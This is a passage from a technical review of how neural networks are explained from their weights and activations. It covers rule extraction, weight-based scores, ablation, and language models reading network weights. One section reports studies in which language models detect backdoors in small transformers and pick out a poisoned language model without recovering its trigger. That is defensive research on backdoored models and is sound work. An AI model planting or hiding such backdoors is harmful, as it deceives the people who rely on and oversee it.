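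Prophecy can also try to prove a rule with Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples. If Marabou establishes that none exist, the rule holds for every input in the range searched. Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For the rule for 2, it ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the attempt took 20 minutes in total. The search covers only pixel values and activations between the lowest and highest that occurred among the training images supporting the rule, so an image outside those ranges could satisfy the rule's conditions and still receive a different answer.

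When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the range it searches, if necessary to a single training image, where the proof is certain to succeed. So it matters how much of the original range a successful proof covers.

Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They used a network with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and 288,165 training inputs. A rule from a middle layer can divide a difficult proof into two easier ones, one showing that certain flight situations always produce the rule's activation pattern and the other showing that this pattern always leads to the required advice. The rule is helpful here even if nobody can say what its neurons stand for.

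Rules for errors could also warn users when a network is likely to be wrong. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools. SelfChecker compares each layer's activations with those of training examples from each class, and raises an alarm if most of the layers it has selected indicate a different answer from the network's. DeepInfer uses the network's parameters to work out conditions that the inputs should meet. DeepInfer generally performed best on both tables and images, after the researchers adapted it for images. Only Prophecy handled both without changes. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop Prophecy, so they had no obvious reason to favour DeepInfer.

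In earlier tests on popular image datasets, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. At those rates, if a network with 95% accuracy made 10,000 predictions, SelfChecker would raise an alarm for about 303 of the 500 wrong predictions and 194 of the 9,500 correct ones. Pinconschi and colleagues found it hard to reproduce the published results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer, even with the original code and data, and even harder to run either tool on other networks.

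### Decision paths

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, use activations and weights to trace a decision back to its inputs. They run the network on one input, start at the output and keep each neuron in the last hidden layer whose contribution exceeds a fixed minimum and makes up at least a chosen share of the total. They then apply the same test to the neurons that feed the ones they kept, and so on back to the inputs. The result is a decision path, and the paths for several inputs can be merged into a decision tree.

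For input A in the network with two hidden neurons, h₁ contributes 5 to the output and h₂ contributes nothing, so only h₁ stays in the path. x₁ contributes 6 to h₁ and x₂ contributes −1, for a total of 5, so their shares are 120% and −20%. The published formula excludes x₂, so the path consists of x₁, h₁ and the output.

The path does not show that x₂ counts against the decision. If x₂ rose from 1 to 4, the output would fall from 3 to 0. The path omits inputs with large negative contributions along with inputs that contribute nothing, although the former may come close to reversing the answer. One of the paper's examples refers to absolute values instead, which would keep large negative contributions, so the formula may not match the software exactly.

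Seidel and Borghoff built a prototype in Java that reads networks saved by Keras. It also handles convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, by converting them into an equivalent form with explicit neurons and connections. Two sliders control how large a contribution must be to be included in a path. A stricter threshold makes the paths clearer but less accurate, so the user has to decide how much accuracy to give up for clarity.

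The paper calls the resulting trees equivalent to the network but leaves measuring how often the two agree to future work. It would be simple to run both on new inputs and count the disagreements. Without that measurement, the prototype shows only that software can produce the trees, whereas the local linear map described earlier reproduces the network's output exactly within its region.

### Chance patterns and selected examples

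Some patterns in an activation record occur by chance, and their number grows with the number of neurons. Suppose a layer has 263,168 neurons, and each has an even chance of being on or off for any image, independently of the others and of what the image shows. A researcher records the layer's activations for five images of cars and five of trucks. The probability that a given neuron is on for all the cars and off for all the trucks is 1 in 1,024, so about 257 neurons would look like perfect car detectors.

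Gopinath and colleagues recorded exactly that many activations per image when they applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. CLIP had classified 98% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks correctly. The researchers searched for activations that distinguished all 97 errors from 400 of the correct answers. Their figures imply that they used 348 images to find the rules and 149 to test them.

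| Rule predicts | Precision on training images | Precision on test images | Share of this outcome among all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Wrong answer | 100% | 36.4% | 32.9% |

The last column, calculated from the reported figures, gives the precision of picking test images at random. The rule for correct answers did no better than random picking. Of the 11 images picked out by the rule for wrong answers, 4 were errors, and picking 11 at random would have found between 3 and 4 on average. The paper presents the rules as a sign that the method has potential for such models, but these test results give no evidence of that. The drop from 100% resembles the one for Bullinaria's word groups, since in both cases the researchers had many more activations than examples.

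Testing many neurons for significance creates a similar problem. If none of the 25 neurons in the last test by Das and colleagues had responded differently to the two kinds of sentences, one or two would probably still have reached p < 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.002, and 22 of the 23 significant neurons would still pass. Chance is therefore a smaller concern in that study than the choice of comparison sentences and the inconsistent figures.

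Showing only some neurons or inputs can mislead readers, even when no statistical test is involved. The news study based its labels on a comparison between articles that produced at least 80% of a neuron's highest activation and articles that produced less than 20%. It left out the articles in between, although a neuron activated at half its maximum also affects the output. If a paper showed only the neurons with convincing labels, readers wouldn't know that 39 of the 64 neurons lacked one. Heatmaps of a few scans, such as those in the brain tumour case discussed later, may also be unrepresentative.

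Researchers can detect many chance patterns by testing them on new inputs, as Prophecy does, or by repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels, as Bullinaria did. If Prophecy found equally neat rules after researchers shuffled the "correct" and "wrong" labels on the CLIP images, the neatness of the original rules would not be evidence of a real pattern. To check a neuron's label, researchers could give that label to other neurons at random and count how many still passed the test. In the news study, many would probably pass, because seven neurons share nearly the same label about Iraq and Gaza.

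## Tests of explanations read from weights

Saved weights are the same for every input, so a score calculated from them doesn't depend on which examples someone recorded. But the weights alone don't show which neurons a particular input activates. Tests with known answers can measure how much this affects the scores' accuracy. Most of these tests generate data from a formula, train a network on the data and check whether the scores recover the formula. Such a test can also fail because the network never learned the formula, so a stricter test uses a network whose internal design is known.

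### Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight product

Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, gives each input one score for the whole network. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along every route from the input to the output, then adds up the products. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) describes this version. The connection-weight product of Olden and colleagues does the same but keeps the signs of the weights. For the network with two hidden neurons, the two methods give the following scores.

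| Input | Route through h₁ | Route through h₂ | Garson | Connection-weight product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 × 1 = 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 4 | 0 |
| x₂ | −1 × 1 = −1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | 1 |

Garson's scores give x₁ a share of 57% and x₂ a share of 43%. Other versions first convert each hidden neuron's incoming weights into shares that add up to 1. If they then multiply these shares by the output weights, x₁ gets 56%; otherwise it gets 58%. Rescaling a neuron would change the 56% figure.

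The connection-weight product is the unmasked product of weight matrices discussed earlier. It gives the correct slope only where both hidden neurons are on, so it scores x₁ as 0 even though x₁ has a slope of 2 near input A and −2 near input B. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the product is proportional to the average slope if every hidden neuron is on for the same share of cases. An input that raises the output in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half can then score zero, however much it affects each one.

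Garson's algorithm, by contrast, can give a high score to an input that has no effect. If both hidden neurons had biases large enough to keep them on for every input, x₁ would have no effect, but its score would still be 4. The score is better understood as an upper limit on how steeply the output can respond to an input. In the small network, the limits are 4 and 3, but the steepest slope that occurs is 2 for both inputs.

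In 2004, Olden, Joy and Death compared these and other methods on simulated data with known relationships. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings of the inputs was 0.92 for the connection-weight product and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other. The simulation is much better evidence than a comparison on field data, where nobody knows the true ranking. But it doesn't rule out failures like the one for x₁, because a method can rank inputs well when each has a fairly steady effect and still miss an input whose effect changes direction. The choice between the two methods also depends partly on what "important" means, since the connection-weight product measures an input's net effect and Garson's algorithm measures its possible effect.

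### Finding inputs that act together

Neither score shows interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the formula x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ interact as a group of three. More exactly, a group of inputs interacts if the function does not equal any sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group.

Tsang and colleagues developed Neural Interaction Detection (NID) to find interactions between inputs from a network's weights. They prove that inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden neuron, because otherwise the network just adds their separate effects. In a fully connected network, nearly all inputs reach every hidden neuron, so NID also estimates how strongly a group of inputs interacts at each neuron in the first hidden layer. It multiplies the group's smallest absolute weight into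 the neuron by the neuron's influence on the output, which it calculates from the later layers in the same way as Garson's algorithm. It then adds up the results over all neurons in the layer. It uses the smallest weight so that a group scores zero at any neuron where one of its inputs has a weight of zero.

In the small network, NID gives the pair x₁ and x₂ a score of 3, adding 1 × 1 from h₁ and 1 × 2 from h₂. The two inputs interact because the effect of x₁ depends on which neurons x₂ helps to turn on. But NID does not use the biases, so the score would still be 3 if large biases kept both neurons on and made the network linear.

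Checking every possible group of inputs would take too long for many datasets, since even 30 inputs form more than a billion groups. At each neuron, NID considers only the group of inputs with the two largest weights, then the group with the three largest, and so on up to all 30. This makes 29 groups per neuron, or at most 4,060 for the 140 neurons in the first layer of the networks tested.

The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers on data from ten formulas and checked whether pairs that interact scored higher than pairs that don't. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The first four rows are statistical methods that analyze the data without a neural network.

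| Method | Average over ten formulas | Formula 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.698 | 0.730 |
| RuleFit | 0.764 | 0.811 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| NID, ordinary network | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| NID, network with extra single-input parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The network in the last row has small additional networks that each receive one input. They are meant to absorb effects that involve no interaction, which an ordinary network may spread across shared neurons. Adding them raised the AUC for one formula from 0.85 to 0.996, but caused a problem on formula 6, which contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). The single-input networks approximated this term as three separate parabolas, and NID then gave the three inputs weak interaction scores. The test counts this as an error, but the scores may correctly describe the network, since it approximated the term without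 the interaction.

Tsang and colleagues also had difficulty with formula 7, where the other methods did no better, and with interlinked pairs such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. They chose the smallest weight over five other kinds of average because it worked best on the same ten formulas, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The networks were also trained with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero. Anyone who has a network trained without this penalty can still calculate the scores, but these tests don't show how reliable they would be.

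The true interactions in real data are unknown, so the researchers used four real datasets to test whether the interactions they found improved predictions. They started with a model that treats every input separately and added the highest-ranked interactions. This closed 98% to 101% of the performance gap between that model and the full network. For house prices in California, two interactions were enough, and the strongest was between longitude and latitude. The interactions are therefore useful for prediction, though a different set might have done as well.

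### Returning weights to their starting values

NID and the two older scores describe a whole network, whereas Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou use weights to explain how a network classifies a single image. Their method XWP, described in the first section, resets one pixel's weights to their starting values. A variant, XWPᶜ, keeps that pixel's trained weights and resets the first-layer weights of all the other pixels. In both cases, the score is the original output for the class being explained minus the new output for that class.

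The score depends on the random starting weights. For input A, if both weights attached to x₁ started at 0.5, restoring those values lowers the small network's output from 3 to 1.5, so x₁ scores 1.5. If they started at −0.5, the output falls to −2 and x₁ scores 5. In a network with 784 inputs, starting weights are usually much smaller, which makes the scores more stable but also brings XWP close to setting the pixel to zero, a method it is meant to improve on. The two methods would be identical if the starting weights were all zero. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou observe that XWP heatmaps often look much like those from occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

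They tested both versions on their 784-400-100-10 network, trained once on Fashion MNIST and once on Typeface MNIST, a collection of 29,900 images of printed digits. Accuracy typically exceeded 90%. The five comparison methods were occlusion, Shapley values, RISE, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Shapley values average a pixel's effect over many combinations of the other pixels, RISE uses random masks, integrated gradients add up slopes between a reference image and the real one, and LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers.

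"Average drop" in the table is the average relative loss of confidence after removing the 20% of pixels that a method ranks highest, so higher is better. "Deletion" is the area under the confidence curve as one removes the pixels in order of importance, so lower is better.

| Method | Digits: average drop | Digits: deletion | Clothing: average drop | Clothing: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.636 | 0.489 |
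| Shapley values | 0.357 | 0.095 | 0.633 | 0.491 |
| RISE | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.622 | 0.564 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.350 | 0.157 | 0.661 | 0.461 |
| LRP | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.645 | 0.551 |
| XWP | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.647 | 0.473 |
| XWPᶜ | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.655 | 0.524 |

Neither XWP nor XWPᶜ ranked first on any measure, but XWPᶜ was second on average drop for both datasets. XWP did better than classical occlusion on both measures for clothing but worse on both for digits. XWPᶜ did better than occlusion on average drop but worse on deletion. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the approach outperforms occlusion.

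There was no known answer to compare the scores with. Both measures also remove pixels from the image, which produces the unfamiliar inputs that the method was designed to avoid. The researchers also value the clean heatmaps, but the cleanness may follow from the arithmetic. If black pixels enter the network as zeros, changing their weights has no effect, so XWP gives every black background pixel a score of exactly zero. It does this even if the network relies on those pixels being black, for example to distinguish a 3 from an 8 by the gaps on the left side of the 3.

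### Language models that name a network's task

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could identify what a small network had been trained to do from its raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment with networks that play simple video games (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

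These networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Their input is a 10-by-10 grid for each kind of object, such as the player, obstacles and targets, and the prompt identifies each grid. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, and both models fell to chance. This shows that they had used the arrangement of the weights rather than just guessing a popular game. A weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases with real weights, which was not much better than its 4 of 14 with shuffled ones.

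Most of the information came from the first layer. If an input is always zero during training, its weights are never updated and keep their small starting values. A map of the size of each grid cell's weights therefore roughly shows where objects appeared. Goworek and colleagues drew such maps, in which a person can see the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man without help from a language model. The digit shapes in some of Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou's first-layer images are readable for a similar reason.

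The researchers trained networks on three more games to test whether the models understood more than the layout. Astra examined each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes and the name of the game, in all three runs | That the player hits a mole with the "do nothing" action |
| An asteroid falls towards a moving ship | Moving hazards and a target on the bottom row | That the ship fires the hazards |
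| A shooter confined to the middle row | The layout, and in one run that "up" and "down" fire shots | That missed shots reappear on the other side |

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a much shorter time, learned to use only six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six, which is good evidence that it was reading the weights. But it called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. A map of first-layer weights can't show a game's rules, because those are reflected in how the network responds to combinations of objects and which action it then chooses.

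The same study contains a much stricter known-answer test, with the opposite result. Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout directly, without training, and described what each part was for. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, and the network used 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Opus 5.5 and Astra then each received the weights and the rules of the game, were told not to run the network, and translated the network into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also matched the original design, in which two neurons track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land.

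For this network, the weights and architecture were enough to explain it completely in familiar terms. This was easier because the network was a short program written as weights. A network trained in the usual way for the same game had almost no zero weights, and half of its weights were smaller than 0.08 in absolute value. The study took three days, and most tests had one to five runs. Language models from the two families under test wrote most of the code.

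### Networks that are not fully connected

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of convolutional networks with about 125,000 parameters each. These networks slide small filters across an image before two fully connected layers produce the answer. Claude had no tools and no information about which images the networks had been trained on.

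The model's local observations were accurate. Only two of the 164 quoted values or groups of values that Ahmed checked and counted were wrong. The model worked out from the stored batch normalisation averages that some networks had stopped training after about three steps. It also found that the output weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, divide the ten classes into vehicles and animals.

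Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions, which changes neither the network's accuracy nor the images it recognises. The model found the same division at the new positions but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It described cars and ships as four-legged animals. It had apparently recalled the class names from the well-known dataset.

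The model made similar errors with less familiar images. It described a network that classified satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly linked a greenish feature to one of the outputs but labeled that output "frog" when it stood for trees. It also identified all three networks trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. After Ahmed shuffled the weights, the model's answer was still CIFAR-10, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

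The model reported that it read the first and last layers closely but traced little of the layers between them. In one session, it followed only 7 of the 77 channels in the last convolutional layer. It also sampled 10 of the 78 hidden neurons and concluded that the evidence for a class decreased from the top of the image to the bottom, but across all 78 neurons the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. A person would also find it hard to trace 125,000 weights by hand. The model's reports about its own work are indirect evidence because they may be inaccurate, and Ahmed ran most tests only once.

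Ahmed proposes a more direct test, asking for a network's exact output for a given input. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) uses a related design for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. It asks a language model to predict the classes of 16 inputs, then to predict them again after a hidden neuron is ablated. A control version of the prompt omits the weights to measure how many correct answers come from guessing. These questions have exact answers, and knowledge of famous datasets does not help in answering them.

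Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. In these transformers, an attention layer combines information from different words and passes it to a fully connected part with 16 hidden neurons. The researchers first tried to make the language model calculate the fully connected part's output in one step, but accuracy stopped at 45%, which the model could reach from the input alone, without using the weights. When the model instead performed one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did everything else, together they simulated unseen transformers with 99% accuracy. This shows that a language model can learn to calculate with weights, but a few lines of code would do the same multiplications without errors.

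The second experiment tested whether the language model could detect backdoors, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. The researchers trained the model to answer questions such as whether a network had unusually large weights or dead neurons. None of its training examples had a backdoor. It reached an AUC of 0.93 at distinguishing 50 clean networks from 50 with a backdoor. Across four kinds of backdoor, two of them designed to be hard to detect, the AUC was 0.81.

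A simple statistical detector did slightly better than the language model on standard backdoors (0.927 against 0.889 in the mixed test), but it fell to 0.445 on faint ones, where the language model scored 0.774. The language model therefore worked on more kinds of backdoor, but it had to flag 20% of clean networks to detect 94% of the standard ones. If 10 out of 1,000 networks had a standard backdoor, it would find about 9 and raise 198 false alarms.

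Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit in larger transformers. Astra compared the weights of a language model that had been poisoned throughout its training with those of a clean one, and picked out the poisoned model in all 10 attempts. It never identified the trigger or what the trigger did.

### Recovering training examples

Training makes the first layer's weights resemble the training data. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's incoming weights is the input times the neuron's outgoing weight if the neuron is on, and zero if it is off. Plain gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of the training image to the incoming weights of every neuron that the image turns on. After training, each neuron's incoming weights are their starting values plus a weighted sum of training images.

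One such sum does not reveal the images in it. The inputs A (3, 1) and B (1, 3) add up to (4, 4), and so do two copies of (2, 2). But different images turn on different neurons, so a wide network contains many different sums of the same images. In 2022, Haim and colleagues used this to reconstruct training images from the parameters alone. They relied on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. After long training, and apart from an overall scale, the parameters approach

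θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the example's class, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Each λᵢ is nonnegative, and it is zero unless xᵢ is among the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The method starts with random images and random values of λ and adjusts them until the right-hand side is as close as possible to the saved parameters.

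In one experiment, Haim and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to tell vehicles from animals using 500 small colour photographs, then recovered recognisable versions of many of them. Conditions were favourable because the training set was small and training continued until the network classified every example correctly with almost no remaining error. The theorem also requires that multiplying all parameters by a constant only rescales the output, which restricts where the network may have biases. The method can't recover examples far from the decision boundary because they don't appear in the formula.

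In 2023, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the method to several classes, convolutional networks and other measures of training error. They found that weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made more training images recoverable and improved the quality of the reconstructions. In 2024, Oz and colleagues applied the approach to classifiers trained on the output of large image models. They reconstructed that output for individual training images and used it to produce approximate versions of the high-resolution pictures. Their method also identified good reconstructions without using the real training images. The earlier work had compared a large number of candidates with those images, which someone who has only the parameter file can't do.

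In 2025, Refael and colleagues questioned the reliability of such reconstructions. They proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other training sets fit the same condition, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. In their experiments, training data were harder to reconstruct from networks that had trained for longer, even though those networks satisfied the theorem's condition more closely. A reconstructed photograph of a car may therefore look realistic partly because of assumptions made in the search, and one can't confirm from the parameters alone that the photograph was in the training set.

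## Tests of explanations read from activations

The studies described earlier recorded activations without changing the networks. Researchers can test whether a neuron matters by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. They can also check an explanation with a known-answer test. Both kinds of test suggest that a strong or easily named activation is weak evidence that a neuron is important. Interventions can also mislead, and their results often depend on a choice the researcher makes before the test.

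### What to put in a neuron's place

Researchers who ablate a neuron usually set its activation to zero. The main alternative is to set it to its average over a set of inputs. In the network with two hidden neurons, h₁ has an activation of 5 for input A and 0 for input B, so its average over the two is 2.5.

| Input | Original output | Output with h₁ = 0 | Output with h₁ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
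| A | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Replacing h₁ with zero affects A but not B, while replacing it with its average affects both equally. The first replacement measures what the neuron adds compared with being off, and the second measures how much the later layers depend on it to distinguish inputs.

Setting a neuron to zero differs most from setting it to its average when the neuron never switches off. If a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received during training. The output may then change a lot, even though the neuron carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to 10 would change little. For a neuron that is off for most inputs, zero is a common value, but its average may never occur.

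Experiments have not settled whether replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average does less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018) found that averages harmed convolutional networks significantly more than zeros did. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, 2018) could not generally reproduce this in fully connected networks. Their results depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which they removed neurons. In some networks, the average did less damage in the first hidden layer and zero did less in the second. A claim that a neuron is important is therefore more convincing if it holds for both replacements.

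Setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero may not remove its effect if it has a bias. A ReLU neuron with a bias of 2, for example, would still output 2. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, where it worked because their fully connected network had no biases. A later study, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), set both the incoming weights and the biases to zero.

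### A rule and its exception

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky measured a neuron's importance by removing it. They defined the neuron's relevance as the network's error without the neuron minus the error with it. They tested this definition on small tasks for which they knew what a good explanation should contain.

In one task, the output always matched input A. Inputs B and C tended to agree with A, and input D was unrelated. The weights reflected these correlations, but the relevance scores singled out A. The table gives averages over 100 networks. The last row gives a quick estimate of relevance that avoids running the whole training set once for every neuron.

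| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden neuron | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

In another task, the network had four on-or-off inputs and had to answer yes if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. Training produced one hidden neuron for the rule and one for the exception. By Mozer and Smolensky's count, the rule neuron accounts for 15 of the 16 possible input combinations and the exception neuron for one. The estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron.

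When the researchers measured the squared error, as is usual in training, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception. The network learned the exception last, so its remaining error was larger on the exception, and squaring makes small errors count for very little. Only the measure had changed, not the neurons, so anyone who reports the effect of an ablation also has to say how they measured the damage.

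Mozer and Smolensky used the scores to shrink networks by removing the least relevant neuron or input and then retraining. In a task with seven inputs that could be solved using only two, they were left with a sufficient pair in all 100 attempts, while random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time. Because they retrained the network, this tests what a network could do without, which may differ from what the original network used.

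The researchers were surprised that a network often still performed well enough to meet their criterion after they removed a hidden neuron, even without retraining the network.

### Redundancy

A neuron can look unnecessary because another neuron does the same job. Suppose a network answers yes when its output is positive, two neurons each contribute 5 to the output, and the bias is −3. The output is 7. Removing either neuron lowers it to 2, which is still a yes, but removing both lowers it to −3, which changes the answer to no. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither mattered.

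Meyes and colleagues observed this in a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, and 10 outputs. After training, it correctly classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They removed the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer one at a time. The table shows the effects for five of them.

| Neuron removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Main effect |
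|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s misclassified |
| 3 | 25.4 | Many errors, but accuracy on 5s rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Errors mainly among 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Errors mainly among 1s |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little change |

Neuron 6 was one of four that seemed to matter little. A 1.4-point drop in accuracy still means about 140 fewer correct answers, and an explanation of any of those 140 decisions would have to include the neuron. A neuron can have little effect on accuracy over a whole test set and still matter to the output for a particular image.

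The researchers also removed neurons in pairs. When they removed both neurons 12 and 19, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it still recognised with either one alone removed. Removing neurons 4 and 16 together had the strongest effect of this kind. A layer of 20 neurons has only 190 pairs, so it is easy to test them all.

Morcos and colleagues point out that training with dropout can lead a network to store the same information in several neurons, so that losing some of them does less damage. They trained fully connected networks with dropout probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost hardly any accuracy on the training images until the share of ablated neurons exceeded the share that dropout had removed during training. Removing a single neuron from such a network would therefore reveal little about what that neuron does.

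Meyes and colleagues also connected ablation with the saved weights. Removing a neuron tended to do more damage if the distribution of its incoming weights had moved further from its random starting state. For the four neurons whose removal had little effect, this distribution had not changed significantly. The researchers trained 20 more networks and found the same tendency across their 400 first-layer neurons, though a few of the networks were exceptions. Someone who still has the starting weights can therefore make a quick first guess at which neurons matter most before running any ablations.

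### Neurons that respond to one class

A neuron that fires mainly for pictures of shoes is easy to describe, and researchers who attach concepts to neurons tend to look for cases like this. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons are also important. They calculated each neuron's average activation for every class and defined its class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

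where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the neuron most and μ_rest is the average for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for shoes and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that fires only for shoes has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues ablated the neurons of a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many highly selective neurons could be removed with almost no effect. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. They warned that explaining networks through their most selective neurons may be misleading.

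Part of the result may come from measuring overall accuracy. If ten classes are equally common, removing a neuron that affects only one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Amjad and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Zhou and colleagues looked at individual classes in a convolutional network. Removing the ten most informative units for a class lowered detection of that class by more than 40% on average but had little effect on overall accuracy.

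Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, averaging the results over 50 networks for each setting. They recorded only whether each neuron was on or off and calculated its mutual information with the class, which measures how much the neuron's state helps predict the class. They then removed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least informative, because removing them one at a time would have missed redundancy among neurons.

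When the neurons of both layers were ranked together, removing the least informative did more damage than removing neurons at random. When each layer was ranked separately, the result reversed, and the informative neurons were usually the important ones. The results differ because first-layer neurons individually carry little information about the class, but the whole second layer depends on the general patterns they detect. Second-layer neurons are more informative and often redundant.

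In a made-up example, two first-layer neurons have information scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause drops of 10 and 20 points when removed, while two second-layer neurons have scores of 0.6 and 0.7 and cause drops of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the neuron with the higher score causes the larger drop, but across all four neurons, higher scores tend to go with smaller drops. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, is a reason not to compare activation-based scores between layers.

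In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, about 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, which had 500 neurons, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to make classification impossible, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

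The layer-by-layer relationship was very weak for sigmoid networks and unclear for networks trained with batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues also describe a case in which every score based on single neurons must fail. If the class is yes when exactly one of two neurons is on and no otherwise, each neuron alone may give no information about the class, although together they determine it.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, raised the more basic objection that removing a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron at all, because the network developed with that neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalized class selectivity during training and found that convolutional networks could often do with much less of it, with little or no loss of accuracy. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*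 (2020), a follow-up study found that reducing selectivity also made networks more robust to natural corruptions of their inputs. These experiments are good evidence about what networks need in general, but they can't explain a decision by an already trained network, because training with the penalty produces a different network.

### Four measures of importance

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) compared several ways to score a hidden neuron for a given input. The simplest score is the neuron's activation. The second is the activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Mozer and Smolensky's quick estimate was an early form of the second score, applied to the error instead of the output.

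The third measure, which the paper introduced, is conductance. One chooses a baseline input, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input. At each small step, one multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point, and then adds up the products. If F is the output, h the neuron's activation and α the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, the conductance is

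∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) (dh/dα) dα

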